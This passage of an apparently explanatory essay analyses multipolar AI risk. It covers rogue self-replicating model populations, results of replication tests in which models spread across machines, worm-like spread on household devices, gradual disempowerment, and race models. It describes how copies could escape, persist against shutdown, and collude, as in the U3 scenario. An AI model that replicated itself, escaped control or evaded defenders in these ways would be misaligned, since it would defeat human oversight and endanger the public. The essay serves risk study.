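| 20% | +10% | About 9,850 |
| 25% | +5% | About 3,230 |
| 30% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 35% | −5% | About 290 |

Defenders do not have to find every copy at once. If they raise the share they shut down from 20% to 35% a month, the population after two years is more than 30 times smaller than it would have been at 20%. A small change in the copies' favor has an equally large effect on population size in the other direction.

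The formula assumes that all the copies descend from the original 1,000. If anyone can download the model, people may keep launching new copies. Suppose they launch 100 a month while *b* is 0.30 and *k* is 0.35. The population then settles at 100 ÷ 0.05, or 2,000 copies, instead of dying out. Defenders who could wipe out a single escape would face a permanent population whose size depended on how many people kept adding to it. This is the main way that widely held weights make the problem worse.

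Growth also can't continue at the same rate forever, because the copies will eventually use up the easy targets and the most profitable frauds, and *b* will fall. But *k* may fall too, if the copies that survive are the ones that hide best.

### Tests of whether models can copy themselves

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on the skills that replication requires. Its benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 tasks, which include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The institute reported results for 11 tasks, which covered obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping the model running. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

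The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and keep their access. In a real attempt, a model would also have to complete every stage in order without being noticed. A model with an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of any model trying to replicate without being told to.

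In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, tested the whole sequence, in which a model had to break into a computer, transfer the files, and start a working copy that could attack the next computer. The Croatian news report *AI modeli sami provaljivali u računala i širili se bez ljudske pomoći*, from tportal, gives the success rates. Claude and GPT models had to install Alibaba's open Qwen models because their own weights are not public.

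| Model doing the work | Model it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% |
| A smaller Qwen model | Itself | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 81% |

After a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread through four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the test, though they said the last copy could have continued.

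In the best result, a closed model spread an open model from a different lineage. A population that a Claude model started this way would consist of Qwen models. So keeping a strong model's weights secret would not be enough to stop it from starting a rogue population if a weaker model's weights were public.

A low success rate is not very reassuring if a copy can keep trying. A copy that succeeds 19% of the time and makes ten attempts before anyone shuts it down will leave about two new copies on average, enough for the population to grow. But each failed attempt also gives somebody a chance to notice, so the success rate in a test has to be considered together with how much attention the attempts would attract, which a controlled test does not measure.

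Palisade had deliberately put weaknesses in the computers. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results on a business network with even moderate monitoring. He also pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes of weights through a company's network after each break-in would be very conspicuous. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert who considered it infeasible for anything as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate this way, because it would need too many resources.

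#### Small models on household devices

Part of that objection doesn't apply to small models. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of whether such models could spread across cheap devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A 9-billion-parameter model got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In another test, the researchers divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each. None had enough memory for the whole model, but together they could run it slowly.

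The researchers also built a simulated network of eight devices and infected one with an AI *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. GLM-5.2, the large open model that Z.ai released in June, reached all eight devices in four of five trials. It was the only open model tested that completed every step. Smaller models managed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a new copy rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

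Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. That would put them only about six months behind a model that needs much better hardware. A population of small models might double every few days, which is slow for a worm but very fast compared with the illustrative numbers above. If it doubled every four days, one infected device could become a million in 80 days, provided there were enough vulnerable devices. Defenders would have to shut down half the copies every four days just to stop the population from growing.

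Critics doubt that the experiment supports such a forecast. Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, who objects that Anthropic's testing software launched the programs, that the researchers explicitly told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. These are good reasons not to treat the result as a demonstration of a real outbreak. The login objection is weaker for household devices than for a bank, since many household devices are badly protected. But matching GLM-5.2 in a simplified test doesn't show that a program could survive on the real internet, so even if the estimate for the end of 2026 is right, we can't use it to predict when a working worm will appear.

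The number of copies can also overstate what a rogue population can do. A model that runs slowly across 15 television boxes can do much less in a day than one in a data centre. A million infected boxes would hold fewer than 70,000 such copies. This population might be very hard to remove but still too weak to do much. It would become more dangerous if its copies could download better models as developers published them.

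### The Rogue Replication Timeline and events in 2026

Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) is an alternative version of the *AI 2027* scenario in which rogue populations appear in mid-2026. Early that year, a developer builds the first AI that can replicate over the cloud without human control. About six months later, somebody publishes the weights of a similarly capable model. Some people run it carelessly, and others deliberately send out copies with instructions and some starting cryptocurrency.

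By November 2026, about 100,000 copies are running. About 70% exist to make money, 20% conduct cyberwarfare for states, 7% have miscellaneous goals, and 3% are destructive. Many still follow their original instructions, but Ånestrand counts them as rogue because nobody can control them anymore. This blurs the distinction between misuse and misalignment. A copy told to destroy humanity begins as misuse, while one that retrains itself to remove its safeguards and accidentally picks up a destructive goal is closer to misalignment.

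These early copies do limited damage. They hack about as well as human professionals, and most of their attacks on infrastructure fail, although they choose targets that human criminals would usually leave alone, such as disaster relief. The situation gets worse in 2027, when China steals a stronger model, Agent-2, and the United States uses the same model for cyberwarfare. Agent-2 rents computing power from several cloud providers. One provider notices the strange pattern of purchases, but it or one of its employees copies the weights and sells access to them instead of telling the authorities. Agent-2 soon replaces most of the existing rogue copies, and by April there are about a million.

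The scenario requires very fast growth at the start. If the wave began with 1,000 copies in July 2026, it would have to more than triple every month to reach 100,000 by November. From then until April 2027, growth slows to just under 60% a month.

Several of the scenario's ingredients appeared more or less on time, but the population did not.

| In the scenario | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
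| A model can replicate without human control by early 2026 | In May, models copied themselves between deliberately vulnerable computers |
| A capable open model starts the first wave in mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 came out in June and later completed a simplified replication test, but no wave is known to have followed |
| People send out agents to make money | Criminals built an agent that used hijacked models and mined cryptocurrency |
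| About 100,000 rogue copies exist by November | Nobody has publicly confirmed a rogue population of any size |

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes between breaking into a system, breaking out of one, full escape, and infiltration by an insider. Sourbut wrote on 9 October that AI agents had already done the first two, with the attack on Hugging Face as his main example, and that full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical.

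The word "rogue" can describe AI agents that exceed their task without setting up a population of their own, as happened on a cloud platform run by the Chinese company Tencent. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* reports that independent researchers found many agents there trying to get around the protections of a mapping service. The agents were trying to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. Tencent confirmed that they came from tests of other companies' models. The researchers found no evidence that the agents had got into private systems or coordinated in real time.

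The same researchers warned that there were probably more undiscovered groups of agents on the internet. Outsiders found the Tencent agents, so a small rogue population could well have escaped notice. A population of 100,000 copies would be harder to miss, since it would need a great deal of hardware and would probably leave many victims. But whoever notices first may have a financial reason to keep quiet, as with Ånestrand's cloud provider.

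Most plausibly, the scenario was too early about replication in real conditions, though roughly right about when open models would acquire many of the skills. It may also have overestimated how many people would launch such agents as soon as they could. The evidence is not yet enough to tell these two explanations apart.

### Whether defenders would win

The main objection to the threat is that defenders have far more computing power and better models. Ånestrand accepts much of this. *What if Agent 4 breaks out*, his earlier comparison of several scenarios, describes the first rogue AIs in his timeline as too unintelligent to be a major concern. In the timeline itself, these AIs lack the computing power for serious self-improvement, and AI companies use their better models to help governments find them.

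The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the best models also give defenders some warning, between when they first see a dangerous ability and when it becomes cheap and widespread. Open models are about four months behind the frontier, so the warning might last only about that long. Defenders could use the time to find weaknesses and improve identity checks at cloud providers, but many people would not install the fixes that quickly.

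A reader of the LessWrong copy of *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* proposed a stronger use of the lead. Before an open model could do much harm, the leading developer could have its own, more capable model check whether the open one was misaligned or whether terrorists could retrain it. If either was true, the developer could lobby for laws against open models. However, terrorists could retrain almost any open model, because removing its safeguards is so cheap. The proposal therefore amounts to a ban on publishing capable weights, which would have to come before publication and cover developers in other countries.

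The reply to the main objection is that better models do not automatically produce a high *k*. Defenders may find a weakness in an old television box within seconds but have no way to fix it if the manufacturer has stopped sending updates and the owner doesn't know anything is wrong. Copies that rent computing power from an ordinary cloud provider are easier to shut down, but somebody has to distinguish them from paying customers. In Ånestrand's scenario, governments could remove all the rogue copies only by shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much, so they go after the most harmful copies first and tolerate many of the rest.

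So the objection gives more reason to doubt that rogue copies would cause a catastrophe than to doubt that they would survive. Weak copies might persist for years, as some ordinary computer viruses do, while better-equipped defenders prevent them from doing anything decisive. Defenders are less likely to succeed if open models become able to help with mass killing, because defenders would then have to stop nearly every harmful copy instead of limiting the number of copies.

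The defenders' advantage also depends on their best models not working against them. In *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, one of the stories Ånestrand compares, some copies of a system called U3 secretly escape while others keep working inside the company that built it. The two groups work together, and U3 keeps improving mainly in the company's own data centres, so the escaped copies do not need enough computing power to compete with the leading developer. A defence that relied on the company's best model would be relying on U3. This scenario is closer to a takeover by one lineage than to a contest among many weak ones.

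## Diffuse capability: selection and gradual loss of human control

People could lose control of the world even if no AI system escapes or plots a takeover. The systems might all have owners and do roughly what their users ask, while companies and governments keep handing decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster than people. Competition may favour AI systems whose behaviour is bad for people, and institutions that no longer need people may stop serving them.

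### The argument from natural selection

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals differ (variation), later ones resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds spread faster than others (differential fitness). These conditions don't require genes. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will easily meet all three, since users adapt them to different jobs, developers build new versions from old ones, and some versions sell better than others.

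Selection favours whatever spreads, whether or not it is good for people. In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second kind of agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and competitors may copy it. A system that is hard to remove from a company's operations will also tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks calls such systems selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

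Evolution has also produced cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that AI systems would cooperate with people. Animals help those that can repay them, and people would have little to offer much more capable systems. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems would have far more in common with each other than with us.

He argues that competition already erodes safety, citing the change from programs like Deep Blue, IBM's 1997 chess computer, whose rules engineers could read, to neural networks whose reasoning they mostly can't. This shows that developers will give up a useful safety property for better performance, but not that the newer systems are more selfish.

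### Breeding and wild evolution

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection only in a weak sense. Engineers make large, deliberate changes and can partly predict the effects, whereas evolution in the wild works mostly through small random variations. AI developers also borrow from any competitor, while animals inherit mainly from their parents. This borrowing mixes lineages and leaves less for selection to act on.

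Their main objection is that developers and buyers select which systems to copy, much as breeders select which dogs to breed. According to an article on the website Human Progress, most dog breeds are friendly after millennia of selection because breeders selected against aggression. Fierce competition between breeders would not change this as long as customers wanted gentle dogs.

Borrowing between developers may not be reassuring, because it could spread a bad trait faster, as bacteria spread antibiotic resistance by sharing genes. The comparison with breeding is harder to answer, but some customers want fierce dogs, and some companies may want an agent that breaks the law discreetly, regardless of what its victims would prefer. Breeders also can select only for traits they can observe. Charles Ofria's simulated organisms evolved to hide their fast reproduction from his tests. Similarly,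 customers who reward an AI for seeming helpful may end up with one that flatters them.

Human selection therefore makes it less likely that AI systems will evolve an animal's drive to dominate. It does much less to prevent flattery, hidden rule-breaking, or dependence on systems that nobody can switch off without serious harm.

The two sides mostly agree about AI systems that reproduce without human supervision. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AIs competing in this way could be a grave danger. *Evolvable AI* (2026), by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. According to a press release from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, the three want human control over AI reproduction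 to be centralised and complete. Boudry replies in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the ecosystem scenario is further away than they suggest.

Such an ecosystem would most obviously start with a rogue population, but copies of one published model are nearly identical, so selection would have little variation to act on unless the copies retrained themselves or switched to other models. Boudry and Friederich make the same point about computer viruses, most of which spread without mutating.

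### How fast a trait could spread

If one variant of AI grows faster than the rest by a fraction *g* each month, then after *t* months

variant ÷ rest = (variant ÷ rest at the start) × (1 + *g*)^*t*

A variant with 1% of deployments is outnumbered 99 to 1, so it needs to grow 99-fold relative to its competitors to reach half of all deployments. This takes about 94 months (ln 99 ÷ ln 1.05) with a growth advantage of 5% a month, and about 25 months with an advantage of 20%.

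| Starting share | Months to reach half, growing 5% a month faster | Months to reach half, growing 20% a month faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 142 | 38 |
| 1% | 94 | 25 |
| 10% | 45 | 12 |

Nobody has measured such an advantage for a harmful trait, so these rates are illustrative. A slow-spreading trait would be easy to overlook. With a 5% monthly advantage, a variant that starts with 1% of deployments would still have less than 2% after a year and about 3% after two.

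A slow spread also gives people many chances to interrupt it. Developers replace their models far more often than every 94 months, so the trait would have to survive many replacements, compared with only a few if the advantage were 20%. Regulators could also cancel out the advantage by removing some of the variant's copies each month, about 5% in the 94-month case and 17% in the 20% case.

The calculation assumes that the trait causes the growth, or at least continues to accompany whatever does. A model may instead spread because its developer bundles it with popular office software. That model may also flatter people, but the next successful one may not.

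Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, worried in a January 2026 essay that even well-aligned systems could lose out in the long run to systems that give nothing to people. How soon this would happen depends on how much helping people slows a system's growth. Suppose two groups of AI systems start with equal resources, and one doubles them every year while the other gives a tenth of its gains to people and grows by 90%. The generous group's share of the total would take about 90 years to fall to 1%. If the two groups grew by 10% and 9% a year instead, it would take about 500 years. People who still had some influence would have a long time to change the rules.

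### Critch's production webs

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or AI is the cause. In the best-known story, companies automate their management because automated competitors make decisions faster. They then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals close faster. Eventually these companies can supply each other with all the materials, machines and electricity they need.

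Critch calls the result a *production web*. Once it can run without human workers or customers, its companies no longer lose money when they harm people, and they gradually use up or destroy things that people need to live. Many people may see the danger, but they cannot agree on when to slow down or by how much.

A *robust agent-agnostic process* is a pressure that would lead to much the same result whichever companies were involved. Here it is the pressure to produce. If one company refuses to automate, others take its customers. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says one should examine the structure of the market, including monopolies, regulation and unions, before examining what any one company does.

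Critics argue that a company whose AI served its shareholders could automate as fully and compete as well as one whose AI did not. It would spend its profits on what the shareholders wanted, which presumably includes their own survival. A company that kills its shareholders seems to have an ordinary misaligned AI, in which case aligning each system with its owner would prevent the disaster.

Critch answers that AI systems aligned with different people can still produce a result that all of those people dislike. Fishing fleets can empty a sea even though every owner wants fish to remain, because no owner gains much by holding back alone. This is a fair answer, but fleet owners can also agree on quotas. AI systems that served their owners well could presumably help them negotiate and enforce similar limits on pollution or land use. The disagreement is then about whether people could make such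 agreements as fast as the economy was changing.

In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to human extinction, and he thought most of this risk fell between 2030 and 2040. This is one person's judgement, and few forecasters put the figure so high.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of argument from the economy to culture and the state. It holds that all three serve people tolerably well because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because these systems depend on human work and thought, so they cannot neglect people too badly. AI could remove this dependence, which would also weaken the deliberate steering.

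| | Why it has needed people | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Wages are about 60% of US output, and consumer spending is about 70% | AI does the work, and less money reaches households |
| Culture | Ideas spread only through people, so ideas that destroy their followers tend to die out | AI systems create ideas and pass them to each other |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate | AI companies pay most of the tax, and AI does the policing and paperwork |

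Some governments already get most of their money from oil and need little from their citizens, which tends to make them less answerable to the public. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could put every government in this position. The comparison is imperfect because even oil-funded governments still need people to staff their armies and police.

Healthy institutions may not be able to correct unhealthy ones. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them, and would have little left to bargain with. Companies that profit from automation could also use their wealth to influence both voters and the government.

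The outcome could be mild or severe. In *relative disempowerment*, people are richer than today but make a shrinking share of decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy. In both cases the early years might look prosperous. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while people do the jobs that AI cannot, then collapse before automation is complete. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) similarly predicts that people will compete first with other people who use AI, and later with AI working alone. Rising wages in the first few years would therefore be weak evidence against the theory.

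*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of human control starts with culture, because culture shapes the values people use to govern everything else. It claims that social media algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but the source it cites is a 2014 essay, which cannot support such a strong causal claim. Kulveit and colleagues make the safer claim that the loss of control could start in the economy, culture or the state and spread to the other two.

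### Criticisms and replies

Machines have been replacing workers since the Industrial Revolution, but labour's share of American output has stayed near 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move to others, whereas AI may do the new tasks better too. This is probably the most important disagreement, and it depends on whether there will still be enough paid work that people do better than AI or that customers want a person to do.

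People who lose their jobs might live on shares in AI companies instead. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would preserve their influence, and cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrialists even though it started from a strong position. But most aristocrats did not go hungry, so the example is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

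Other critics think the theory makes people too passive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI and pay too little attention to people challenging it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to vote and regulate, so they could ban AI from critical sectors or let an AI-run corporation grow only if it has a good record.

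Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that voting could continue while mattering less. Politicians might rely on AI to advise them on laws and to write them, and governments that expected to fall behind other countries would be reluctant to restrict AI. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, but they expect most limits on AI to be temporary, because companies have more reason to evade a limit when it costs more money.

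The critics' case is stronger for the near future. Workers can still strike and governments still need taxpayers, so people can impose limits now. They would have less power to do so once AI had replaced much of their work. The theory therefore only requires people to stay passive until they have lost most of their bargaining power.

### Whether loss of control requires many lineages

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk involving many agents. However, many agents can come from one lineage, and accounts of gradual loss of control differ on what must be numerous for it to occur.

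| Account | What has to be numerous | With only one lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Variants that spread at different rates | Possible but weaker, since versions and customised copies still compete |
| Production webs | Automated companies that compete and trade | Possible if they all rent the same model |
| Gradual disempowerment | Jobs that AI does more cheaply or better than people | Possible, since one supplier could replace workers everywhere |

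A few competing developers are enough to create selection between models. Each developer tries many versions and keeps the ones that score well, and customers then choose among the finished products. Hendrycks describes a hypothetical company whose algorithm dominates the market, so that its careful researchers shape nearly all advanced AI and selection does little harm. He considers this scenario far too optimistic, but it shows that his argument depends on competition more than the other two arguments do.

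An AI monopoly could still displace human labour. If one company supplied every business with AI workers, the businesses would still compete with each other and have reason to replace their staff. The monopolist might slow this by charging high prices, and a government would have only one supplier to regulate. But if that supplier paid most of the country's taxes, the government might be afraid to regulate it.

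More lineages would mean more variation. If each had an independent 10% chance of a trait that helped it spread at people's expense, the chance that at least one had the trait would be 27% with three lineages and 88% with 20. Shared training methods would make the difference smaller. *How to Count AIs* suggests that governments could require developers to train their models in different ways, so that they don't all end up with the same goals. This would make common-cause failure less likely, but it would also increase the variation that selection can act on.

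More lineages also make it harder to keep an agreement on restraint. Suppose developers promise not to sell agents that run companies without supervision, and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping the promise. The chance that all of them keep it is 86% with three developers, but 36% with 20. Published weights make restraint harder still, because an agreement between developers does not bind the people who download their models.

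### How this differs from takeover

In a takeover, at least one system seeks power, and people might stop it if they discover this in time. Gradual loss of control could happen even if every system were honest and obedient, so a search for hidden goals would find nothing. Kulveit and colleagues instead suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy, how many major business decisions AI makes, and whether people can still understand the laws that govern them.

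People can hand decisions to AI without losing control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI, somewhat as airline passengers choose their destination without flying the plane. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A parliament that lets AI draft its laws has only delegated a task if it can still reject the drafts and find people to write better ones. If no person understands the law any more, the right to reject drafts may give parliament very little control.

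These cases are misalignment catastrophes only if the AI's goals were unintended. That would be true if developers tried to build honest models but competition filled the economy with deceptive ones, causing people to permanently lose control. It would also be true of a production web whose systems maximised output when their owners had wanted prosperity. But if every system does what its owner wants and people still lose their influence, the failure is institutional. More obedient models would not prevent that, and might speed it up by making AI a better substitute for people.

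## Whether more lineages raise or lower the risk

An additional lineage might be misaligned, or it might stop another lineage that is misaligned. Whether adding one makes catastrophe more likely depends on how many lineages have to be misaligned before people lose control.

### Weakest-link and best-shot risks

With a *weakest-link risk*, one misaligned lineage is enough to cause a catastrophe. For example, if a misaligned system could release a pandemic that nobody could contain, it would not matter that three other lineages were aligned. With a *best-shot risk*, a catastrophe happens only if every lineage is misaligned, because one aligned lineage can prevent it. A takeover would be a best-shot risk if any aligned system of similar strength could expose the plot and protect people from it. Some threats fall between these extremes, such as collusion between lineages, which needs at least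 two misaligned ones.

Suppose there are *n* lineages, and each has a probability *p* of being misaligned. If they fail independently, then

P(at least one is misaligned) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

P(all are misaligned) = *p*^*n*

If each of four lineages independently has a 30% chance of being misaligned, the probability that at least one is misaligned is 76%, and the probability that all four are is 0.8%.

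However, lineages share training methods and other possible sources of failure. Let *c* be the probability of a common cause that makes every lineage misaligned, and let *q* be the probability that a lineage goes wrong for reasons of its own when there is no common cause. For each lineage's total risk to stay at *p*, *q* has to be (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*). The formulas become

P(at least one is misaligned) = 1 − (1 − *c*) × (1 − *q*)^*n*

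P(all are misaligned) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*^*n*

If the 30% includes a 10% chance of a common cause, *q* is about 22%. The table compares this case with independent failures and with lineages that always fail together.

| Misaligned lineages out of four | Independent failures | 10% common cause | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 76% | 67% | 30% |
| At least two | 35% | 29% | 30% |
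| At least three | 8% | 13% | 30% |
| All four | 0.8% | 10% | 30% |

The common cause slightly reduces the weakest-link risk but makes the best-shot risk about 12 times as large. It also limits how much extra lineages can help.

| Number of lineages, with a 10% common cause | At least one misaligned | All misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 46% | 14% |
| 3 | 58% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 10% |
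| 10 | 93% | 10% |

The second lineage provides most of the protection. After the third, more lineages barely reduce the best-shot risk (that all are misaligned), while the weakest-link risk (that at least one is misaligned) keeps growing. A different kind of lineage would help more than another similar one. If the fourth lineage were unaffected by the common cause and had an independent 30% chance of misalignment, the probability that all four were misaligned would fall from 10% to about 3%.

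Nobody knows for certain whether one misaligned lineage is enough for a catastrophe. Let *w* be the probability that it is, and assume that otherwise all of them have to be misaligned. With a 10% common cause, four lineages are safer than one only if *w* is below about 35%. Two lineages are safer than one if *w* is below 50%, however correlated their failures are, unless they always fail together, in which case the risk is the same as with one.

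These calculations assume that the lineages are close enough in capability to affect one another. If the leader is too far ahead for anyone to stop, the risk is the leader's own 30%. They also assume that each lineage's chance of misalignment stays the same when competitors appear, but in the race models below it changes.

### Arguments for more lineages

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask readers to imagine that each new superintelligent system has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one system defeats all the others, the winner has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a large population of systems survives, about 10% of them will be aligned and can act as humanity's advocates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people are more likely to survive in the second case. They add that people might keep some influence even without many aligned systems, as small countries do by joining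 coalitions.

The thought experiment depends on having many independent lineages. With four, the chance that at least one is aligned is only 34%, and it takes about 20 to raise this to 88%. Copies of one model count as a single lineage. If most misalignment has a common cause, even a thousand lineages might not include an aligned one.

A guarantee that a tenth of the systems will be aligned also isn't obviously better than a 10% chance that a single winner will be. Someone who cared only about how much of the future served human purposes might expect a tenth of it either way. The case for the guarantee is much stronger for someone who mainly wants humanity to survive, since a small share of the world's resources could support everyone alive today. But the aligned tenth would have to protect people from the other nine tenths, and may fail if killing people is much easier than protecting them.

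If an aligned superintelligence and a misaligned one were evenly matched, human support might also decide a conflict between them, even though people could never defeat either system themselves. But people would first have to work out which system to support. In the AI Futures Project's scenario with an aligned rival, human experts could not tell from the tests which of the two systems was misaligned.

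Competition gives developers a reason to look for faults in each other's models. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that companies may publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, and may build safer systems if customers want them and can tell which are safer. It calls this a "race to the top". A debate between two AI systems would also be more convincing if the systems came from unrelated lineages, because they would be less likely to be deceiving the judges together.

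One careful developer might also find a reliable way to align powerful AI and share it, or produce convincing evidence that the usual training methods lead to scheming. On this view, having five projects, two of which have solved alignment, is safer than having a single project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. Sceptics reply that a company might keep a valuable alignment method secret, and that perhaps only a few hundred people could check whether it worked. Even with evidence of danger, the other developers might not stop unless a government made them.

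Supporters of a world with many systems also argue that it would give developers more than one attempt at alignment. Developers learned to make language models fairly well behaved by trying methods on earlier models, and researchers in 2015 could hardly have worked out those methods in advance. There would be no second attempt if the first superintelligence took over, but if other systems kept a misaligned one in check, developers could learn from it and improve its successor. This is a good argument against letting any system become unstoppable, but a weaker one for having many developers, because a single developer can also learn from each generation of models.

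### Arguments for fewer lineages

A common argument for having fewer projects compares building a highly capable AI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems, where nobody can be sure which is which before drawing. More projects mean more draws. If a misaligned system does more harm than an aligned one can prevent, people should build as few systems as possible and inspect each one carefully before building another. Competition may make misaligned systems more likely and speed up development, but the argument works even if nobody is racing.

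The argument that more lineages raise the risk depends on the claim that attacking humanity is easier than defending it. People are easy to kill, and threats against their families can often make them cooperate. An aligned system that appeared three months before a misaligned one might not have time to protect everyone. Perhaps it could prevent the misaligned system from appearing by controlling the world's advanced computing hardware, but that would centralise AI development anyway.

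This claim is probably stronger for some types of attack than for others. In cybersecurity, defence may be easier when both sides invest heavily, so an aligned lineage could provide a lot of protection. With engineered diseases, one successful attack might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Human societies survive with some murderers and fraudsters because most people cooperate to restrain them. A world with a few misaligned AI systems might survive in the same way, but only if no single system can do irreversible damage before the others respond.

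The number of lineages is also a poor measure of the number of chances for a catastrophe. A monopolist that releases one model a year for five years, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, runs a total risk of about 23%. Four developers that release one such model each run a total risk of about 19%. To reduce the number of chances, a government would have to limit how many risky systems developers build as well as how many developers there are.

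More projects also give thieves more targets. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. With three projects, the thief might have only a 33% chance of success against each, but if their defences fail independently, the chance of at least one theft is 70%. Any theft would make a rogue population more likely.

Forethought thinks a single Western project would be harder to steal from but would also provoke more determined attacks, possibly before its defences were ready. A project big enough to replace all the others might have more staff and buildings to protect than the others combined. The US government could also help to secure several companies rather than a single project. Forethought therefore considers the overall effect on security unclear.

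### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model

Several careful developers might be safer than one, but competition could make all of them less careful, which would increase both weakest-link and best-shot risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this might happen.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. For example, a team with capability 1.4 and safety 0.6 scores 0.8 and loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.9.

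The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called *enmity*. If *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can benefit by changing its own choice alone. Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and every team starts with the same safety level. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε × *s* × *e* ÷ μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1 ÷ *n*, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance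 of disaster. Gain and loss are equal when

*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or *s* is 1 if this comes to more than 1. With μ at 2 and *e* at 1, two teams choose complete safety, while five choose only 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. A team with many rivals wins less often, so it bears the cost of its own carelessness less often. The benefit of a small cut in safety stays the same.

#### How information can raise the danger

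The teams might instead know only their own capabilities, or everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster in a fierce race where skill matters little (μ = 2, *e* = 1) and in a milder one where skill matters more (μ = 5, *e* = 0.5).

| What each team knows | Fierce race, 2 teams | Fierce race, 5 teams | Mild race, 2 teams | Mild race, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
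| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

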